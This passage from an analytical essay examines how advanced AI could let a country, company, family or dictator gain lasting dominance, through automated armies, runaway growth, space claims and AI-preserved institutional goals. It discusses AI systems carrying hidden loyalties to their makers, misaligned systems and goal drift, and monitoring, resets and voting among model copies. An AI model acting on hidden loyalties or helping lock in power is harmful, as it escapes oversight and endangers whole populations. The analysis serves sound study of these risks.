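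An army can also come to depend on fewer people long before it has robot soldiers. Steckler cites an official who said that image-recognition software raised the number of targets the American military could process each day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. Unless the number of staff grew as quickly, each person now has much less time to question a target. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that human supervision of autonomous weapons turns into rubber-stamping under such conditions, because people trust the machine and have little time to check it.

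A coup might not need a fully automated army. Forethought observes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening. A small automated guard in the capital could therefore be dangerous even if the rest of the army remained human. But those battalions won because thousands of other soldiers stood aside, as the Libyan army did in 1969. Human soldiers outside the capital might be more willing to fight robots than their own colleagues.

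### Rivals, borders and trust

A government that buys AI from several suppliers is harder to capture through hidden loyalties in those systems. If it uses three suppliers, and each independently has a 10% chance of supplying a compromised system, the chance that all three systems are compromised is 0.1%. But if all three suppliers used the same company's AI to design their systems, one hidden loyalty could spread to all of them, and the chance could be close to 10%. Rival agencies, such as the police and the army, give similar protection only if their systems are also separate, because agencies that use the same model might fail together.

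Taking over one government doesn't give anyone control of the world. Gaddafi ruled Libya for 42 years, but in 2011 parts of his army changed sides during an uprising and NATO aircraft attacked his forces. Loyal AI soldiers might have prevented the defections but not the air strikes. A coup would be more dangerous to the rest of the world in a country with a large lead in AI, since other countries might be unable to intervene.

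Leaders may also hesitate to rely on AI systems that they can't check. A president with an automated army would depend on the company that built it and might fear that the company secretly controlled it, much as American officials feared that Anthropic would interfere with Claude. The system might also be misaligned.

But a dictator has to weigh these risks against the risk from his own allies, who have overthrown far more dictators than popular uprisings have. A dictator who expects his generals to betray him might accept a fairly unreliable AI system as the safer choice. He could also keep both the generals and the AI system, and use each to watch the other, until he trusted the AI system enough to dismiss the generals.

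## Growing faster than every rival

A country whose economy grows faster than every other for long enough will produce nearly all the world's output, even if its rivals also get richer. It can become dominant this way without a coup or a conquest. How long this takes depends on its starting share of world output and on the gap between the growth rates.

### How a growth gap changes a country's share

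Let s be a country's share of world output, g its yearly growth rate, and h the growth rate of the rest of the world. The ratio of the country's output to everyone else's is s / (1 − s). Each year the top of this ratio grows by a factor of 1 + g and the bottom by 1 + h, so

new ratio = old ratio × (1 + g) / (1 + h)

A country with 25% of world output produces a third as much as the rest of the world combined. To reach 99%, it has to produce 99 times as much as the rest, so the ratio of its output to theirs has to rise 297-fold. If the country grows at 30% a year and the rest of the world at 3%, the ratio rises by a factor of 1.262 each year, and the country needs ln 297 / ln 1.262, or about 24 years. If the growth rates are 4% and 2%, it needs about 293 years.

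| Starting share | Growth, against the rest of the world | Years to reach half | Years to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with 25% | 4% against 2% | 57 | 293 |
| Country with 25% | 30% against 3% | 5 | 24 |
| Company with 1% | 30% against 3% | 20 | 39 |
| Company with 0.15%, about Walmart's share | 30% against 3% | 28 | 48 |

In the 24-year case, the rest of the world's economy would double while its share fell from 75% to 1%. Nobody would have to get poorer, so rivals might not notice a clear moment to resist.

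No large economy has ever grown at 30% a year for long. Davidson (2021), in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, defines "explosive" growth as world output growing by at least 30% a year. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years, but growth in world output has sped up a lot over the last 10,000 years.

A shorter burst of growth would still have lasting effects. If the country with 25% grew at 30% for only ten years, it would reach 77%. If the rest of the world then grew at 4% a year and that country at 2%, it would take 120 years to fall back to 25%.

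### How Britain and the United States lost their leads

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain produced about 3% of world output in 1700, 9% in 1870 and 8% in 1913. Britain roughly tripled its share between 1700 and 1870 by growing only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world.

Britain tried to keep its technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of textile machinery until 1843. But in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America having memorized the designs, and he helped build a successful mill in Rhode Island. Germany and the United States later developed their own steel, chemical and electrical industries. By Paul Bairoch's estimates, Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from 23% in 1880 to 14% in 1913, when the American share was 32%. British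 output still grew over that period, as Standard Oil's did while its share of the oil market fell.

The American lead peaked after the Second World War, which had wrecked Europe and Japan. Records for 1945 are poor, so the common claim that the United States produced half the world's output that year is uncertain. Maddison estimates that the American share was 27% in 1950 and 22% in 1973. At market exchange rates, it was about 40% in 1960, compared with 26% now.

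The United States helped other countries catch up. It wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union, so it sent aid to Western Europe and opened its market to Japanese goods. Japan's economy grew at about 9% a year between 1950 and 1973, largely by adopting machines and methods that already existed.

Poorer countries later did the same. RealClearWorld's *The Resurgence of the Rest* (2021) reports that developing countries' share of world GDP rose from 17% in 2000 to 35% in the early 2010s. Higher commodity prices and stronger currencies explain part of this rise, and growth in many of these countries then slowed.

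### Could one country outgrow the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that AGI could make a country's economic lead grow instead of shrink. He calls his conclusions tentative and considers only economics, not whether rivals would go to war to stop the leader.

Today a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI and advanced robots it could, and those workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Davidson expects growth to speed up as an economy gets larger. He illustrates this with the equation

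Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Two economies of sizes 60 and 40, with k equal to 0.001, would at first grow at 6% and 4% a year. After 15 years they would reach 600 and 100, and the larger one's share would have risen from 60% to 86%. Eighteen months later its share would be 98%. Within a few more months the equation gives infinite output, which is impossible, so it can describe growth only until some physical limit slows it.

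**Trade.** Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if every country got AGI at once, the rest of the world could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

He thinks AI could take the United States past that point. He says that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The US share is about 25%, so it can't rise eightfold. The comparison works only for the ratio of a country's output to the rest of the world's, which for the United States would rise from 1/3 to 8/3. Maddison's figures show an eightfold rise in Britain's ratio only if we start in 1500, long before industrialisation. From 1700 to 1870 it rose about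 3.3-fold. The same rise would give the United States about 53% of world output, which is barely past that point.

The leading country would still depend on others, because no country can make advanced chips alone. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If the leader stopped trading, its output might fall by two-thirds. Davidson replies that everyone else's might fall just as much, which would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged. An economy that doubled every year would also recover quickly. By threatening to stop trading, the leader could get a deal that let it keep extending its lead.

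Davidson is most convinced by the objection that rivals can copy new technologies, while the leader has to discover each one. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built its R1 model partly by copying and improving American training techniques. If a company sells access to its model, a competitor can train on the model's answers. Other countries can also buy robots or chips and take them apart.

The leader's companies would have a profit incentive to spread its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a lot by helping, say, German factories build robots. Germany would then have robots that could build more robots. The US government could ban such sales, but customers might turn to a Chinese supplier.

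Davidson therefore thinks that the leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. A small group that had seized the government might make that effort. The United States and its allies, which together already produce more than half of world output, might also do so by extending their controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries.

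If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49 by forming a bloc, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Partners might foresee this and refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

Even if technology did spread, poorer countries might not catch up as they did before. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that poor countries have grown quickly because modern machines make the labour of their many workers much more valuable. If machines could do all the work, this advantage would disappear, and a country's income would depend mainly on how much capital it already had. Countries with oil or minerals might still gain, but payments for natural resources make up only about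 5% of world income.

Davidson also thinks it unlikely but plausible that one company could outgrow the world. It would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more than half of the world's physical capital, such as machines and buildings. The world has about $400 trillion of such capital. A company that started with $1 trillion could reach $512 trillion in nine months if its machines doubled in number every month. If they doubled once a year, it would have only $1.7 trillion by then, and a rival might have caught up with its models. Davidson first expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, but later decided that an intelligence explosion in software could make it much shorter.

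### Evidence for an intelligence explosion

A country could gain a large lead if its AI systems began to improve AI much faster than human researchers can. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that AI systems are doing a growing share of the company's development work and speeding it up. It also says that AI can't yet design and develop its successor without people, and that reaching that point is not inevitable. Anthropic sells these systems, so its account of their usefulness is not independent.

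*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), is the most careful attempt to work out whether this process could sustain itself. It measures progress in algorithms by how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of ability. Matching GPT-2, an early language model, on a basic test of predicting text took about 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019, an improvement of about 2.5 times a year.

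The question is whether this rate would keep rising if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. The condition is

a + bc > 1

The letters *a*, *b* and *c* are elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms can make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and *a* measures this effect on the amount of improvement per year. Better algorithms also make AI systems more capable, which *c* measures, and more capable systems speed up research, which *b* measures.

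The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage. If algorithms are 1% better and yearly improvements are also 1% larger, the growth rate stays the same. With made-up values of 0.4 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.6 for c, the total is 0.7, so progress slows. If AI became good enough at research to raise b to 1.2, the total would be 1.12, and progress would speed up by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point rise would make research 2.4 times as productive, short of the 4 times needed.

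AI was speeding up AI research in 2026, but the researchers found no self-sustaining loop. They did find signs that the 9% figure was rising. In a note for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), two of them call the estimate "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The figure depends heavily on engineers' reports of their own productivity, so the gap between 9% and 15% is too uncertain to be reassuring.

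Full automation of AI research wouldn't guarantee an explosion either. New ideas might become harder to find more quickly than AI gets better at finding them. Research might also run short of good data or of computing power for experiments. And AI could become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work, which could leave a country with a huge lead in software but an ordinary economy.

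An explosion would make a small lead much more valuable. If progress became ten times as fast, a country six months ahead would lead by five years' worth of progress at the old pace. It might also find secrets easier to keep, because fewer people would need to know them. But a rival that stole a copy of the model would gain those five years at once. A rival could also catch up without theft if progress slowed near some limit.

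### Claiming resources in space

Growth on Earth must eventually slow, and then rivals could catch up with the leader. Davidson argues that the leader could prevent this by using its temporary lead to claim resources in space. Space has far more energy to capture than Earth, which receives less than a billionth of what the Sun emits. A country with 90% of world output that took 90% of the solar system's resources would keep its advantage even after everyone else had the same technology.

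A country could also increase its share if the first to reach space took almost everything there. Whether this would happen depends on how fast machines could copy themselves. Suppose two countries use identical machines, but one starts a year earlier. If the number of machines doubles every year, the early country will have twice as many as the other, or two-thirds of the total. If it doubles every month, the early country will have 4,096 times as many, until it runs out of material.

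William MacAskill extends the argument to other stars in his essay for Forethought. He estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. If star systems belonged to whoever reached them first, early power would turn into lasting power. Auctioning them would favour whoever was richest at the time.

This is the most speculative part of the case, since it depends on self-copying factories that nobody has built. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, but this is weak protection because a country can leave the treaty with a year's notice, and since 2015 American law has let companies own what they mine in space. Rivals on Earth could also attack launch sites before a claim became secure.

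### Private fortunes

A rich family, like a country, can outgrow the economy around it. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become more concentrated when the return on capital is higher than the economy's growth rate. If a family earns 5% a year on its fortune and reinvests all of it while the economy grows at 2%, the fortune doubles relative to the economy in about 24 years.

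Few families reinvest everything. Mankiw (2015), in *Yes, r > g. So What?*, estimates that a rich family spends about 3% of its wealth each year and pays about 2% in taxes, and that division among a growing number of heirs reduces each heir's share by another 2% a year. So r would have to exceed g by at least 7 percentage points for each heir's fortune to keep up with the economy. In the example above the gap is only 3 points, so each heir's fortune would shrink by about 4% a year relative to the economy.

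Average returns also hide losses. An article on VoxEU notes that the measured r includes a reward for taking risks. A fortune that rises by 50% one year and falls by 40% the next has an average return of 5% a year, but ends up 10% smaller. Arnott and Bernstein (2015) add charitable giving and bad investments to the ways families lose their wealth (Arnott runs an investment firm).

Piketty (2015) wrote that he did not see r > g as the only or even the main tool for understanding changes in wealth in the twentieth century. He also stressed political shocks and changes in institutions.

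Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer. As people accumulated capital, each extra machine earned less, and workers earned more because they had more machines to use. Capital has usually received 20–40% of income in rich countries. If robots could do all the work, extra machines would no longer need extra workers, and capital's share could approach 100%.

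If nearly all income came from capital, the economy would grow at roughly its rate of return multiplied by the share of income that people saved. With a return of 30%, a family that saved 90% of its income would grow its fortune by 27% a year. If everyone else saved half, their wealth would grow by 15%, and the family's share of the world's wealth would double about every seven years. Splitting the fortune among heirs would still take away about 2% a year, which is little compared with 27% growth.

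Rich investors might also earn higher returns because much of the value of AI companies builds up before they sell shares to the public. Trammell and Patel report that private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They also expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending the money, since an heir who wasted a fortune could no longer earn it back by working.

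Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise but doubts that it would approach 100%. Accumulation could push it that high only if investors always earned enough to keep adding capital, however much already existed. Rapid progress makes this harder because new machines make old ones obsolete. If machines lost 30% of their value each year and savers wanted a 3% return, new machines would have to earn more than 33% a year forever. Otherwise, accumulation would stop, perhaps when capital received 70% or 80% of income.

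That is a good objection to the claim that capital would take everything, but concentrated wealth would still be a concern. The richest 1% of American households already own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and they could become far more powerful with capital's share at 70%.

Trammell and Patel propose a worldwide progressive tax on capital. Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying it. Suppose investors insist on earning 5% after tax, and governments take half of their returns. Investors will then build only machines that earn at least 10% before tax. With fewer machines, workers will produce less and earn lower wages. This objection matters as long as most people live on wages, but much less if AI has already replaced their work.

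Capital could also move to countries that didn't tax it. If investors started with equal amounts of capital in two countries and put all their returns into the one with the lower tax, they would have twice as much capital there as in the other after about eight years at a 5% return. At a 100% return, this would take about seven months. A low-tax country might then outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it, so private fortunes could help one state pull ahead.

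### How rivals bring down dominant powers

A dominant state can lose its position because a rival conquers it, competes with it or sets an example that the dominant state's people want to follow. Rivals often do more than one of these at once.

The Tokugawa shoguns kept Japan largely at peace for about 250 years. They tightly controlled the regional lords and let in almost no Europeans except a few Dutch traders at Nagasaki, but they couldn't control what other countries invented. In July 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogun's government had no navy that could resist him and signed a treaty the next year. Its weakness encouraged its domestic enemies, who overthrew it in 1868 and then copied Western factories and armies.

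Nobody invaded the Soviet Union after 1945, but its rivals still threatened it by competing with it and by the example they set. Its economy was perhaps half the size of the American one, so matching American military spending took twice the share of its output. Western estimates for the 1980s put its military spending at around 15% of output, compared with about 6% in the United States. People in Eastern Europe could also see that life was better in the West. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in September 1989, thousands of East Germans left through Hungary, and the Berlin Wall opened two months later.

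In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe benefited because nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire. Rulers competed for trade, soldiers and inventions, so none of them could stop a new idea everywhere. Portugal turned Columbus down, but Spain backed him. When the Chinese court ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s, the sailors had no other Chinese ruler to ask for support.

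Competition between states can't fully explain Europe's later wealth, since Europe was divided for more than a thousand years before it industrialised. Competition also led to constant wars. Still, a world government would remove the benefits of competition that Scheidel describes. If it made a bad decision, there would be no neighbouring state to do better, and its critics would have no other country to move to.

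### One hegemon or several secure powers

A large share of world output doesn't automatically let a country conquer its rivals. South Korea's economy is more than fifty times the size of North Korea's, but the North's regime survives, partly because it has nuclear weapons. The leader in AI might have 99% of world output and still be unable to disarm a country that could destroy its cities.

AI might help the leader build better defences, but they would have to be almost perfect. If a rival fired 100 warheads and the defence had an independent 99% chance of intercepting each one, there would be a 63% chance that at least one got through. Reducing that to 1% would require a 99.99% chance of intercepting each warhead. A rival that expected such a defence soon would also have a reason to attack before it was ready.

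The other stable possibility is that defence continues to take far fewer resources than attack, so several powers can each hold what they have. MacAskill notes that earlier defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, were temporary. Constantinople's land walls kept out attackers for about a thousand years before Ottoman cannon broke through them in 1453. A defensive advantage might last if it still held once little was left to invent.

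In a world of secure powers, conquest would end, but governments might still compete and influence one another by example. People could still compare governments, and some could move. However, a cruel government would also be safe from outsiders who wanted to help its people, and it could close its borders. A hegemon would have no foreign competition, so its rule would last unless its leaders changed their minds or it broke apart from within.

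Having several independent powers instead of one hegemon makes it much more likely that some people live under permanent tyranny, but much less likely that everyone does. If each power has a 10% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, then with one hegemon there is a 10% chance that everyone lives under tyranny. With ten independent powers, the chance that at least one becomes a tyranny is 65%, but the chance that all ten do is 1 in 10 billion. If the ten powers have equal populations, the expected share of people living under tyranny is 10% in both cases.

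### The United States and China

Neither leading AI power has a growth gap like the one in the 24-year example. In 2025 the American economy grew by about 2%, slightly slower than the world average, and China reported growth of about 5%. China's growth has been slowing, and it produces about 17% of world output at market exchange rates. Even if it kept growing at 5% while everyone else grew at 3%, it would take about 82 years to reach half of world output.

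American companies control most of the world's AI computing capacity, and the United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since 2022. China has close to 30% of the world's manufacturing, generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and installs over half of the world's new industrial robots. The United States is better placed if the lead depends mainly on software and chips, and China is if it depends on building robots and power stations quickly. Davidson also thinks a massive industrial build-up could put China ahead.

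Both countries have nuclear weapons, and neither can make the most advanced chips without foreign companies. Today the United States could reach more than half of world output only by counting its allies, including Japan and the main European economies. It would also need the Netherlands for chip-making machines and Taiwan for most of the chips. If such a bloc outgrew the rest of the world, its smaller members would have to trust the United States not to outgrow them in turn.

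## Succession, changing goals and new technology

Even a state that no rival can defeat has to replace its leaders when they die. The new leaders may want different things, officials may reinterpret the founders' ideas, and inventions may give power to people who had none. AI could stop these changes, but only if AI systems keep the goals people give them.

### What changes when a dictator dies

Stalin died in March 1953. Within three years his successors had freed more than a million prisoners, and Nikita Khrushchev had denounced him at a party congress. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives and began moving China towards a market economy. The Soviet Communist Party kept power until 1991 and the Chinese Communist Party still governs, but both ruled very differently after these leaders died.

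Bryan Caplan believes that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in both countries. In extracts from his work published by Econlib (2005), he argues that a totalitarian regime needs successors who believe in it as firmly as its founders did if it is to last. But to keep up with freer countries, it has to let future leaders learn about them, which can weaken their belief in the regime. He therefore fears any technology that solves the succession problem, and any move towards a world government, which would leave future leaders with no other system to compare with their own.

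In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan argues that revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to power, so little improves until their generation dies. He describes Mikhail Gorbachev, by contrast, as a cautious and slightly squeamish opportunist who loosened controls without seeing the danger. In his account, by the time Gorbachev understood it, only mass killing could have saved his position.

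Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is less worried about dictators who don't age. In the interview *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he describes applying a Cox proportional hazards model to a database of political leaders. The model estimates how much a factor such as age multiplies the risk of an event, in this case losing power. When he removed the effect of age, authoritarian leaders' average time in power, about 12 years, rose by only four years. He says few dictators die at home in bed because most are brought down by the dangerous people around them.

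Wiblin and Harris report Caplan's view that a Stalin who never aged would have had an 80% chance of still ruling Russia in 2018, 65 years after he actually died. If he had faced the constant risk implied by dictators' average of 16 years in power, his chance would have been less than 2%. An 80% chance requires a risk of losing power of about 0.34% a year, roughly one-eighteenth of that average risk. Stalin was much safer than the average dictator because he had killed most of his potential rivals. But in late 1952 he began attacking senior colleagues such as Vyacheslav Molotov, which gave them a strong reason to get rid of him. His chance of lasting until 2018 was probably well above 2% and well below 80%.

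Much of the remaining disagreement arises because Sandberg estimated how long a leader stays in office, while Caplan cares about what the regime believes. A general who overthrows a dictator may govern just as the dictator did. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found in 2016 that the regime survived in 92% of the 79 cases since 1946 in which a dictator died in office. A leader's death can still change a surviving regime, as Stalin's and Mao's did, but North Korea has twice passed power from father to son without comparable change.

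Sandberg's figure of four extra years also depends on how dangerous a dictator's allies are. If we treat each risk as constant, an average rule of 12 years means an 8.3% risk each year that the rule ends. An average of 16 years without ageing means that other causes make up 6.25 percentage points of that risk. Suppose AI surveillance cut those other risks by 90%. Dictators would then rule for about 37 years on average if they aged and 160 if they didn't, so ending ageing would add more than 120 years instead of four.

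Dictators may already be getting safer from their rivals. Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Better medicine could explain the rise, but so could better methods of holding on to power.

Caplan puts the chance of permanent totalitarianism within the next 1,000 years at 5%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. The article itself considers the risk much lower, because most long-lasting tyrannies would still end eventually. A later version says such outcomes are not particularly likely but cannot be dismissed.

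### How founding families lost their companies

Many American business families lost control of their companies by selling shares, often while the founder or his children were still alive. *Why Has There Been So Little Block Holding in America?* (Becht and DeLong, 2005) traces how this happened. William Vanderbilt sold his majority stake in the New York Central Railway in 1879, and the Guggenheims sold theirs in a large smelting company in 1908–9. Their bankers assured them that a family could dominate the board without a majority if thousands of people each held a few shares, and that selling would let it spread its money over other investments.

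The advice probably worked for some years, but Becht and DeLong conclude that it failed over generations. In 1904 the financial analyst John Moody looked forward to the Rockefellers and J. P. Morgan's bank controlling most of the largest American companies. By the end of 1929, large shareholders controlled only 11% of the 200 largest corporations. In another 44%, managers had apparently taken over and chose their own successors. The economist Gardiner Means compared this arrangement to the Catholic Church, where the pope appoints the cardinals who elect the next pope.

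The Ford family was an exception. Its special shares make up only about 2% of Ford's stock but carry 40% of the votes. Several founders of technology companies also hold shares with extra votes. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs just over 9% of the shares for a majority. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta with roughly 13% of the shares, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

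A founder's shares with extra votes usually become ordinary shares if he sells them, but a family can often keep the extra votes by putting the shares in a trust. A founder who didn't age could keep them for centuries. That would protect his control of the company but not the company's position in the market. The Fords kept their extra votes while Ford's share of American car sales fell from more than half in the early 1920s to about an eighth.

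### How AI could preserve an institution's goals

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that would not need successors. Its founders would store their goals in an AI system, which could discuss hundreds of difficult cases with them, learn what they meant, and answer questions about new cases long after they had died. Writing preserves much less, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology.

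The institution would then copy this mind to many places. Because the data is digital, the institution could repair a damaged copy exactly by comparing it with the others. A fire or an earthquake would destroy only the copies in one place. Losing all of them would take a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack.

The AI systems doing the daily work would have to keep learning, and this might change their goals. Before an important decision, the institution could therefore start a fresh copy of the original mind, give it the relevant facts and ask for a judgement. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the constitution means. The institution could also give several fresh copies the same evidence in different orders, since a judgement that depends on the order is not reliable.

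AI systems would do all the essential work, from generating electricity to running the government, and would replace soldiers who might mutiny. Supervisors would check this work but study the material less deeply than the AI workers did, so that whatever changed a worker's goals would be less likely to change a supervisor's. The institution could also keep resetting workers to an earlier state it had already tested.

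Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant institution could assign one AI system to watch each person. They estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power similar to or greater than that of a human brain. At that price, watching 8 billion people all the time would cost about $700 trillion a year, more than six times world GDP. If prices fell sixfold every decade, the low end of the historical range they give, the annual cost would be about $19 trillion after 20 years and $3 trillion after 30. They expect much less surveillance to be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building powerful weapons or a rival institution, or from settling space without permission.

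Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Toby Ord estimates the risk that they permanently destroy civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, civilisation would have a 37% chance of surviving them for a million years. An institution made of AI systems could have better odds, since nuclear-powered machines could keep running after a volcanic eruption that darkened the sky and ruined harvests.

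Copying human rulers might work less well than copying specially designed AI. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that copies of a person could come into conflict because each would care about its own happiness. Each copy of Stalin would also be willing to kill his colleagues for power.

### Which parts are solid

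Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that AI would let people preserve detailed goals without losing information, and that a dominant institution could protect itself from disruption. They are less certain that people could align AI systems and then prevent the systems' goals from drifting. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they also have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

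They are most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, because an institution could stop economic growth and research if it had to. To last a trillion years, it would have to leave Earth and might meet aliens, but they still give at least a 20% chance that this is feasible.

None of this makes permanent institutions likely. People may not want to build something they can't change later, and rival powers may fail to agree on what to preserve. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such disagreement would be a bigger obstacle than the cost. But they also give reasons people might try. Governments might want to ban a dangerous weapon forever, or use jointly designed AI to enforce a compromise that neither side would otherwise trust. Leaders might also want more stability to survive the rapid changes that AGI could bring.

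### Majority votes and shared mistakes

One way to correct mistakes is to ask several copies and follow the majority. If each of three copies independently makes the wrong decision with probability p, the chance of a wrong majority is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers the three ways exactly two copies can be wrong, and the second covers the case where all three are. If p is 1%, the result is about 0.03%, so the majority is wrong about 34 times less often than a single copy. With five copies, the chance of a wrong majority falls to about 0.001%.

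This works well for hardware faults. A particle that flips a bit in one computer has no effect on a computer in another country. But identical models have the same training, so if one misunderstands a rule, the others probably will too.

Suppose that each copy still makes the wrong decision 1% of the time, but that some of these mistakes affect every copy at once.

| Share of a copy's mistakes that affect every copy | Wrong majority of three | Wrong majority of five |
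|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| Half | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| Nine-tenths | 0.90% | 0.90% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

If the copies share half of their mistakes, voting removes only about half of the mistakes, however many copies vote. Using models from different companies may not solve the problem either. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

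Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend majority votes only against drift that is effectively random. For other mistakes, they suggest giving the copies different experiences and letting less-informed copies question better-informed ones. These measures could catch a mistake that a model picked up while working, but they would be much less useful against a mistake in the original, since every reset would restore it.

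### When there is little left to invent

New technology has often helped newcomers overtake established powers, as oil companies outside Standard Oil did when cars created a market for gasoline. This source of change would disappear at technological maturity, when people or AI systems have invented every major technology. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot.

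Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an invention is unlikely to let a powerless group overthrow an institution that already controls most of the world's AI systems, because the institution could use the invention too. They are less sure about computer security. If one set of AI systems ran the whole world, a single hack might do far more damage than it could in a world of many separate governments.

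The period before technological maturity could be very dangerous for rulers. Suppose 1,000 major inventions remain, and each has a 0.1% chance of bringing down the current ruler. The ruler's chance of surviving all of them is about 37%, whether the inventions arrive over 1,000 years or ten. Faster progress would bring more upheaval each year but end it sooner. It would be hard to know when maturity had arrived, since a long period without inventions might mean only that nobody had looked in the right place.

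A ruler could also ban research, much as Japan's rulers almost completely suppressed guns during the country's isolation. That policy lasted until an American fleet arrived in 1853, so such a ban is an option mainly for a government without capable rivals.

### Turning a short hold on power into a long one

Rulers wouldn't need to start with a complete plan for permanent power. In MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", they use each period of secure power to secure a longer one. They might hold power for a very long time even if the risk of failure in each period never fell. For example, 17 periods that start at 10 years and double each time would cover 1.3 million years. With a 90% chance of completing each period, rulers would have about a 17% chance of completing all 17.

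Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give several reasons why each period of stability could make a longer one possible. A government could spread the cost over time and learn from experience how to build more stable AI. It could also begin by preventing wars and coups, and decide centuries later which values to make permanent. An early leader might therefore start the process without intending to lock anything in.

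But each extension would require new decisions, such as whether to replace human guards or let AI systems design their successors. A mistake in any of them could end the ruler's control. The periods might not keep doubling, and a ruler who secured 20 years might not know how to secure the next 40.

Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), adds that a free society has many chances to become locked in, while a locked-in one may never become free again. If 0.1% of free societies became locked in each year and 0.01% of locked-in ones escaped, a society would be locked in about 91% of the time in the long run. This figure depends on the ratio between the two rates, which nobody knows.

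### Why goals might still change

An AI system's understanding of its goal may change as it learns. Suppose founders tell a system to preserve democracy, and centuries later people can make digital copies of themselves. The system has to decide whether a woman and her 1,000 copies get one vote between them or 1,001. The founders never considered this, so either answer could be faithful to their goal or the start of a drift away from it.

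An institution could let one central interpreter settle such questions, or keep its AI systems away from arguments that would make them disagree. An extremely cautious institution could stop all philosophical and technical progress so that new questions rarely came up. But some philosophers believe that careful reflection tends to lead everyone to similar values. If they are right, an institution with different values could keep them only by refusing to reflect.

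Rulers may also change their minds. If an unageing dictator had a 0.1% chance each year of deciding to give up power, the chance that he still wanted it after 1,000 years would be only 37%. MacAskill argues that a ruler shielded from opposing arguments is less likely to reconsider. People may become able to edit their own beliefs and preferences. A dictator could then make sure that he never changed his mind, or a religious believer could choose never to doubt.

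Competition is harder to remove. The economist Robin Hanson argues that rival groups would keep changing because the most productive and aggressive ones would outgrow the rest. As Karnofsky describes this argument, the world could fill up with digital beings that work almost all the time just to survive. If protecting its original values slowed one group's growth from 2% to 1.9% a year, a rival that started at the same size and kept growing at 2% would be about 2.7 times as large after 1,000 years.

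The usual reply is that an AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to grow, because resources are useful for most goals. If so, a system whose goal was to spread a religion could pursue growth as hard as one whose only goal was to expand, and competition would not favour either goal. This reply assumes that a group can protect its goals without slowing its growth much, but the supervisors, resets and bans on research described above would all slow growth to some extent.

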